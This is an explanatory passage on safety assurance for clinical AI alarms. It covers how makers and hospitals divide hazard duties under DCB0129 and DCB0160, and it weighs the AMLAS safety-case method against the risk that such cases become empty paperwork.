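The maker is responsible for the hazards of the product, including its training data, tests, instructions and each new version. The hospital is responsible for whatever depends on the site, such as data links, local thresholds, staffing, staff training and the decision to suspend use of the model. They have to share information, because the hospital sees the incidents and only the maker can tell whether other hospitals have had the same problem.

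England has formalised this division in two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both were mandatory as of February 2024, according to IPEM's *Advice note on software in a medical context* (2024). For each hazard, a maker's log must record a risk rating, the controls, the remaining risk and a plan for monitoring it. Medelic, a company whose software helps sort patients by urgency, says its log has more than 150 hazards and that it reviews each one quarterly.

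A hospital that builds its own alarm has both sets of duties and should assign each set to different people, because the developers are badly placed to decide when to switch off their own model.

### The risk of empty paperwork

One objection to safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a long document can hide a weak argument. AMLAS produces 34 documents or other pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking. A small hospital could spend months filling in templates and never ask whether the nurses trust the alarm. The AI Clinician study counted hazardous decisions in its own training data, which shows how easily a test can favour the system.

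A safety case at least sets out the argument so that others can challenge it. Without one, the hospital would still adopt the alarm based on assumptions, but nobody would have written them down. AMLAS also has rules against self-confirmation, chiefly independent testing on data that the developers have not seen. The 20-bed unit could add a reviewer from another hospital, with full access to the logs, whose job is to argue that the alarm is unsafe.

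That reply is convincing only if the limits are firm and someone outside the project can enforce them. There is also little evidence yet that AMLAS makes patients safer. Published applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace suggest that teams can use it, but Paterson and colleagues are still studying how well it works in practice.
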